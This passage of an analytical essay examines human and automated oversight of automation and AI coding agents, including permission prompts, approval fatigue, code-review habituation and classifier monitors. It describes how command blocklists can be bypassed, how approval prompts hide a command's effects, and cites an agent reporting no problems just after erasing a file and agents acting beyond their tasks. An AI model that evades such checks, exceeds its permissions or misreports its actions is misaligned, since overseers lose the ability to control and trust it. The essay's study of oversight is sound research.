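A rough calculation shows how much this excuses the second officer. Suppose that the GPS fails unnoticed on one voyage in 1,000, and that lookouts report an unexplained light on one normal voyage in 20. Even if a GPS failure always led to such a report, the report would raise the chance of a failure to only about 2%, so ignoring it would be understandable. But three unrelated signs, each equally rare on a normal voyage, would raise the chance to nearly 90%. The second officer had the yellow light, the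 red lights, the missing buoy and the discoloured water. The objection about hindsight therefore doesn't defeat the NTSB's criticism that he ignored several signs. The captain has a better excuse, because nobody had told him about any of these signs.

### Whether automation reduced accidents overall

Aviation provides little support for the half-trust account's claim that failures are worst when automation is partly reliable. If the claim were true, accident rates should be higher with such automation than without it. Kahn and colleagues state that automation has made flying safer overall, but they give no rates. Airbus's accident statistics show a lower rate of fatal accidents for each new generation of airliners, with the lowest rate for those whose computers limit what the pilot can do. Engines, training and air traffic control also improved, so automation does not explain the whole decline.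 But if automation made flying more dangerous, those other improvements must have more than offset the harm.

Better automation can also increase the share of accidents that involve automation, even as it reduces the total. Suppose an airline system without automation has ten fatal accidents per ten million flights. Automation prevents nine of them but causes one new accident, in which the pilots fail to take over. The total falls from ten to two, but one of those two involves automation. Someone who read only the accident reports could conclude that automation was a growing danger.

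How well automation prevents car crashes depends on what it leaves the driver to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, estimated that forward collision warnings combined with automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. In 2024, the institute and its affiliate found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Emergency braking can fail to detect an obstacle, but the driver is still driving and has no reason to stop watching the road, whereas a driver using partial automation has to watch for the system's mistakes.

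This difference supports a narrower version of the half-trust account, that the danger comes from relying on a person to supervise a component that usually works. It does not show that supervised cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones, since the institute found only that they had no clear benefit. Waymo's robotaxis, which have no driver to supervise them, had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the company's own studies. But Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and its software is more capable than the systems in most private cars, so the comparison cannot show how much of Waymo's advantage comes from removing the human supervisor.

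## Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools, so it can run commands and change files as well as answer questions. Most of the evidence on how people review agents comes from programming, where agents first became widely used. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface.

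A programmer who gives an agent a task has to review both its actions and its code. While the agent works, it may ask permission to take an action, such as running a command or reading a file. When it finishes, it hands over code, often as a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins a shared project. Careful review of the code doesn't make up for careless approval of the actions, because an action such as deleting a folder of photographs can do damage that leaves no trace in the code.

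### What an approval prompt leaves out

A permission prompt can reveal little about what an agent's command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "cargo build", a routine command for building programs in the Rust language. An agent fixing a bug has to build the program to test its fix, so it asks the programmer for permission to run the command. The prompt shows only the command's name, but building the program also runs scripts from other people's code that the program depends on. If an attacker has tampered with one of these scripts, it can read the programmer's private login key and change the settings on her computer.

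Information disappears at each stage of such a request. The programmer asked for a result, but the prompt shows a command that the model chose. Before she sees it, the software running the agent may check it against lists of permitted and forbidden commands. These lists match a command's text, not its effect, so a rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. The programmer then has to work out the effect from the same text.

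A user's answer to a permission prompt may cover more than she intended. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a script of several chained commands, and offered an option to stop asking about the editing command in the script. Choosing that option would have let Codex edit other files later without asking.

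Afterwards, the agent's own account may not help. In one case, an agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. Reviewing the pull request won't help either, because the login key and the computer's settings are not part of the project. A programmer could therefore read every word of the prompt, approve the theft of her key and never find out. Her mistake would come from a lack of information, not from complacency or automation bias.

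Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Some described real damage and others only a weakness that could lead to it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports involved both). Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports. Failures of the safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to 218, about twice as many as problems with user review.

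Like accident investigations, these reports leave out the cases where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show that automatic approval is more dangerous. For a rough comparison, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started with permission checks switched off. If that was typical of other agents, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference to safety, and it appeared in 28% of them.

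### Approving 97 requests in 100

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company infers that many users think about the plans and click through the permission requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the figures don't establish it. Most requests are for harmless, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to improve it.

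An approval rate does not reveal the detection rate, d, because nobody knows how many requests were dangerous. To measure d, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked with the agent on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

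This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some of the decline may also come from differences between people, if the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

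The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, the detection rate would have to be several times higher in real work for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

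Many of them check selectively, which makes sense given the effort checking takes. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Selective checking works only if reviewers read enough of each request to recognise the dangerous ones, and most of Anthropic's testers apparently did not.

Salerno and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some could write standing rules in advance, but most of the rules they wrote required the agent to ask them each time. Most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task happened because a person had explicitly approved them.

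Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem more likely to review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

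Even among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long the developers had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

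These answers overstate the danger if the unread requests were harmless. Developers were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without reading them (21% often did) and most likely to do so for requests to access the internet and outside services (36%). We cannot tell how many of those approvals were mistakes without knowing why the agents requested that access.

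### Sensible delegation or neglect

Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

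Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step, while experienced ones watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible if most steps were harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An experienced programmer who lets an agent edit files she can restore saves attention, much like the clerk who stops checking software that rarely makes mistakes.

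But the interruptions are weaker evidence that users are watching closely than they seem. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. If she switched to automatic approval, she would have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so the count would rise even if she watched no more closely. In a sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same data, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

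The comparison is also between different people. Users who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start or had tasks that suited it. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions each group let through, which it would need to know to tell delegation from neglect.

### Whether code reviewers become less careful

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how code review changes with experience. Habituation means responding less to something after meeting it repeatedly. The study used records from about seven months of 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents and had written 11,429 reviews between them, and it compared each person's early reviews with their later ones.

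| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two ends of the range, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

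Yu and colleagues checked three other explanations, one of which was that approval had risen for everyone over time, perhaps because the agents improved. They fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers to distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of these reviewers but with the date for only 46%. This is some evidence for an effect of experience, but the two are hard to separate because a person's tenth review always comes later than her ninth. There were also only 17 reviews to analyse for the typical reviewer.

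In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' pull requests rose, so greater leniency towards all code doesn't explain the agents' rise. Nor does the idea that the agents' later changes were smaller and easier to approve, because their typical size stayed the same.

None of these checks rules out the possibility that the code improved. Yu and colleagues note that the agents received updates during the period and that they had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have learned to get better work out of the agents, since someone who often reviews an agent's code may also be the person who gives it tasks. With practice, she would write clearer requests and learn which jobs suit it. Her approvals would then rise with experience and not with the date, as the study found, even if her standards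 stayed the same. This would also explain why people who reviewed several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts.

If programmers began to give agents the straightforward tasks and keep the awkward ones, that could explain why approval rose for agents' code and fell for people's. The size of the code changes would not reveal this shift, because a two-line change can be very hard to get right.

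Yu and colleagues argue for habituation mainly from the fall in comments. They reason that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But comments do not measure inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to write. If people comment only on changes they don't approve, the rise in approvals explains nearly all of the fall in comments, because the first tenth of reviews had about 1.40 comments for each review without approval and the last tenth had about 1.37. This calculation is rough, since some approvals do come with comments, but better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

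The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that the requests waited longer while reviewers spent less time reading them. The records don't separate waiting from reading, so the drop in reading time is a guess.

Most importantly, the study did not measure missed defects, so it cannot show whether the detection rate fell. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests outright, so they were not simply approving everything unread.

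### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that measured missed defects. In it, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

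In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, although they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those 65, they only made general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases they produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. An employer who counted any extra check as a review would conclude that people had reviewed 92% of the faulty code.

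Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Time spent was a better indicator, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Two-thirds of this agent's first attempts were wrong, so it was not reliable enough to make reviewers complacent. The experiment does not test claim (a), that detection falls as reliability rises. It does show that detection can be poor even when an agent is unreliable, if a defect gives no signal and the reviewer has to think of the right test.

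A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the attentional account, but the second figure comes from only six participants.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps, plans and explanations than its user can follow, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests. She also loses skills she no longer practises, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators, which makes the next error harder to catch.

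AI agents add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve plans because they read well, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed plans, which users are likely to scrutinise even less.

The argument combines a loss of attention with a loss of ability, and the evidence for lost attention is better. The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell during a single session, which is too short a time to lose the ability to recognise such a command. A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey also admitted to growing less careful. Rest might restore the testers' attention, as time away from the AI's marks might restore a doctor's careful search.

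If overseeing agents does lasting harm to people's ability to review work, those who often delegate to agents should find fewer defects. In the experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between experience with agents and catching defects, but with 36 participants they could have missed a moderate loss of ability. Detection also rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. People can evidently get better at oversight if they learn what they missed, which users of real agents seldom do.

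People who rated themselves as advanced in the programming language caught 57% of the silent defects, while beginners caught 17%. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern that people who learn to program with agents may never acquire the skill to check them. Finding out whether that happens would take years, and the studies of agents so far cover months at most.

Nobody has measured the feedback loop, but Anthropic's figures support one of its premises. Users approve 97% of all requests, and the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous ones. If ordinary users behave like the testers, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a typical request as a dangerous one, so a developer would learn almost nothing from their approvals about whether actions were safe.

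To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it is working. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so fast. Adaptation may be difficult for these reasons, but that does not show it will fail. Experienced users have switched from approving steps to interrupting them, which could be an early form of adaptation.

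### When a model does the checking

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several paid plans. In this mode, a classifier model reviews each action and blocks those it judges to be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, who had blocked 13.6%, and its performance did not decline during long sessions.

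Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

A model can rely too much on another component, even though it doesn't get bored or interrupted. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to decide whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a scanner, a program that analyses code without running it. The code came in pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and Liu and Gao changed some of the notes. In a false assurance, the note described a flawed function as containing the safety check it lacked. In a false alarm, the note described a repaired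 function as lacking the check it now had. The models could have refuted either by reading the code.

The false assurances caused several models to miss more flaws. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In a further test, false assurances reduced detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven newer models. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. The DeepSeek model judged more of the repaired functions correctly with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%).

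A likely reason is that an alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. Mammogram readers had a similar weakness when the software failed to mark a cancer. The models resisted false alarms better than the pilots who shut down a healthy engine, but the models had the evidence in the same text and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

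Liu and Gao tested models from four Chinese companies on single functions with invented notes, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Some models seemed unaffected only because they judged nearly everything to be flawed. Telling a model to treat the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new code. Instructions to verify had not helped the students in Skitka's study either.

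Models also overlook problems outside their assigned task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a nodule, a small growth in the lung, and a separate, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the dangerous finding in 8% to 53% of cases.

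Shin compares the models, which could be said to have only followed instructions, to people who miss a gorilla in a film because they were told to count basketball passes. The comparison is loose, because the people did not notice the gorilla, whereas a model may have registered the finding and left it out as off the subject. Either way, the finding is missing from the report. Someone who relies on a model to check that code passes its tests may not learn that the code also exposes customers' passwords.

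Two of the four models were old. Across the seven models in Shin's wider study, the effect ranged from almost none to complete omission, and one leading model usually reported the danger regardless of its task. In a test of 24 cases, a separate model with open-ended instructions recovered every omitted finding.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

A second model adds little if it misses the same errors as the first, and the nine models in the panel described earlier often missed the same ones. In the security experiment, one false note could mislead all the models, even if they had different weaknesses in reading code.

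Suppose two model reviewers each perform like the DeepSeek model, missing 25% of flaws with true notes and 36% with a false assurance. If their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, about 6% of flaws would get past both with true notes and about 13%, roughly twice as many, with the false assurance. Using models from two different companies would not prevent this if both read the same scanner's notes.

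People and models can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of these, or 5%. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The comparison is rough because there were so few refusals, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the testers did not know that a classifier had already passed the command, and people who knew might look less closely.

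## Changing what the reviewer sees and does

Adding a second reviewer helps little if both miss the same errors, so designers also try to help the first reviewer catch more. They can change what she sees, when she sees it, or how she trains. They aim to raise the detection rate, d, without making her reject more of the component's correct answers.

If a new design also raises s, the share of correct answers that she overturns, total errors fall only if

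(1 − r) × (rise in d) > r × (rise in s).

At a reliability of 0.90, overturning one more percentage point of the correct answers cancels the benefit of catching nine more percentage points of the errors. At 0.98, it cancels the benefit of catching 49 more. A clerk who becomes more suspicious will question correct and incorrect entries alike, and will soon add more errors than she removes. A better design helps her tell them apart. An organisation might still accept more wrongly overturned answers for each error caught where a missed error does far more damage than a needless correction, as with a missed cancer.

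### Evidence without a verdict

A component can show the reviewer the evidence and let her draw the conclusion. This keeps her from adopting a wrong answer from the component, though the evidence may still mislead her.

The icing experiment supports a weaker version of this idea. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, in high-risk work, displaying the situation may be better than recommending an action unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But each group had only nine pilots, and neither kind of display was harmless when it was wrong.

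Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a much larger test with a language model. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers tried ten forms of assistance, each showing workers different parts of this output. Of the 1,918 sentences, they concentrated on 280 for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of unassisted workers was right on 71.3%.

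Workers who saw the fact-checker's verdicts, confidence and explanations relied on it too much. Seeing only search results and quotations helped them when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt their accuracy when it was wrong. Workers judged only the 280 difficult sentences, and the fact-checker's verdicts were used for the rest. Showing workers only the search results and quotations raised accuracy across the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%, so accuracy on the difficult sentences must have risen to about 85%.

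As workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, perhaps because they had become better at finding it themselves. Assistance that pointed to an answer became harmful. Showing only evidence also saves less work, because the reviewer still has to reach every conclusion herself.

Withholding the answer can also remove most of the benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI's confidence was low. People who saw the AI's top two answers scored 17.4 percentage points higher than people without help when the AI was right, and 5.3 points higher when it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. Good advice naturally helps more than bad advice, and the bad advice did no measurable harm, so the gap may not be the sign of over-reliance that the paper takes it to be. Other people worked through the questions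 in smaller parts without seeing the AI's answers. They scored about eight points lower than people without help when the AI was right, and did not do significantly better than people who saw the two answers when it was wrong.

### Confidence for each case

A clerk who knows that her software is 97% reliable still doesn't know which three invoices in 100 are likely to be wrong. With a confidence figure for each invoice, she could see which ones to check.

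Suppose the software misreads 30 of 1,000 invoices and marks 100 as doubtful. If 24 of the 30 errors are among those 100, a clerk who checks only the doubtful invoices and catches 80% of their errors will find about 19. At the same catch rate, she would find 24 by checking all 1,000, but that is ten times the work. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, the doubtful group will contain about three errors, and she will find two or three. If she stops checking the other 900 because of those marks, she will find fewer errors than she would with no marks at all.

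Confidence figures are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Well-calibrated figures can still fail to help a reviewer find errors. If software processed 97% of invoices correctly and reported 97% confidence for every one, its figures would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help the clerk decide which invoices to check.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated confidence display for a neural network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Pilots who saw the display had fewer stalls caused by ice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. However, the display gave them one more thing to watch in a busy cockpit.

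*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw an AI's recommendations and confidence did better on three tasks than people alone or the AI alone. For example, when judging whether beer reviews were positive, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its recommendations and confidence scored 89%. The researchers had corrected the AI's poorly calibrated confidence scores beforehand. They did not test recommendations without confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence scores contributed.

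Language models also express confidence through their wording, and that confidence can be badly calibrated. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The researchers multiplied this rate by how often each model was overconfident to predict how often people would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, and the calculation assumes people are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one if both sound confident. Someone who knows the subject would probably reject some of the wrong ones.

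### Making the component's state visible

A reviewer also needs to know whether the component is working normally. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver showed that it had lost its signal, but only in small letters that nobody noticed. A prominent warning would have given the officers a reason to distrust the position when it was wrong, without making them doubt it on other voyages. Displays of a component's status can therefore help reviewers catch more errors while causing little needless doubt, provided that they rarely give false alarms.

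Designers of AI agents often show the steps the agent has taken or plans to take. People who see these steps may still rely on the agent too much, or they may rely on it too little. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, warn that people may accept a plan uncritically because it looks coherent. In research that Jain and colleagues review, showing an AI's steps reduced blind reliance but could also make people rely on the AI too little.

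### Why explanations persuade

In practice, an AI's explanation is usually an argument for its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Designers had hoped that explanations would expose the AI's mistakes, because wrong answers would come with bad reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people. For the reviews, the AI highlighted the words that supported its judgment. For questions from a law school admission test, people saw explanations written by an expert. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate overall than seeing the AI's confidence alone. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's judgment raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were so obvious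 that people learned to ignore it.

Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the reviewer can find a better one. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Explanations written by a language model can be even more persuasive. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

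| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same, with important areas highlighted | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| The same, with a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. An image-recognition model made the predictions, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, generated a justification for whatever prediction it received, so the explanation for a wrong diagnosis could be as fluent as the explanation for a right one.

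On these figures, the language model's explanations would give better average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, because people gained from following an AI that was better than they were. But the explanations also led people to catch fewer of the AI's errors, and average accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an unnecessary doctor's visit.

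Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to expertise, but the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. The prediction alone improved their accuracy by about 26 points and the language model's explanation by about 18, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

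### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation is more likely to expose mistakes if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task again. A reviewer can easily check a route drawn through a maze, for example, by looking for places where it crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money they could earn. Vasconcelos concludes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the balance favours checking.

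In the accounts office, software could outline the figure on the scan that it read as the amount. The clerk could then compare the two in a second or two. A note that the amount was "consistent with this supplier's previous invoices" would be less useful, because she would have to find those invoices to check it. If the outline cut the cost of a check from £2 to 50 pence in the earlier example, checking would remain worthwhile up to a reliability of about 0.994 instead of 0.975. The outline would not help her notice that the supplier had sent the wrong invoice.

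Step-by-step reasoning may also help experts, although the best evidence is less clear than it first appears. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

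Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw GPT-4's reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they didn't, which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The gain came from radiologists accepting more of the correct diagnoses when they saw reasoning, and from GPT-4's accuracy rising from 75% to 80% when it was asked to reason step by step. Some advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy, so the reasoning seems to have reduced needless rejections without making radiologists accept more errors.

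Radiologists who saw ranked lists followed the top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering a sixth. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so the wrong answers at the top of the lists may have been more plausible than its wrong answers in other formats.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers must commit to an answer before they see the component's, they can compare the two. Researchers call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think about a problem before they can proceed.

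Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

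| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people catch more errors but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, the forcing designs would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the gain cannot be credited to answering first in particular. Adding a confidence figure to the immediate suggestion made no measurable difference.

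People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a clearer benefit from answering first. In the experiment, trainee teachers read descriptions of classroom problems and chose both a response and a reason for it. Half of the AI-generated recommendations were misleading. With misleading advice, trainees who answered first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, so answering first did not clearly reduce accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of several percentage points, which would matter if most advice were good.

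In the final block of Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, however, doctors who answered first did worse (52% against 65%). Each group had only 24 doctors, and their scores varied widely. If order made no difference, a gap this large in that block would occur by chance about one time in 11. The trial is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it shows that the method can fail.

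This may be because each disagreement made the doctors doubt themselves instead of the AI. When the trainee teachers disagreed with the AI, they could reread the evidence, which might support their own answer. The doctors could replay the recording, but an ambiguous sound may have done little to restore their confidence.

In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments, whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer made no difference to final accuracy, for either doctors or the public. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Answering first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less willing to accept any advice.

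Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's output takes time. A clerk who had to enter every amount before seeing the software's reading would be doing the whole job by hand. The method makes more sense for a few serious decisions, where the organisation wants an independent opinion anyway. Schlicker and colleagues note that it might also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

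A reviewer of long work can't realistically produce her own version first, but she can answer questions about the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful; people's preferences were also a poor guide to what worked in the meal experiment. Using both kinds of question may have been no better than using one, or even worse.

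### Warnings, practice and real failures

Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice did not overcome complacency. Practice with a good component mainly shows people the component working, and a trainee won't learn from an error she misses unless someone points it out.

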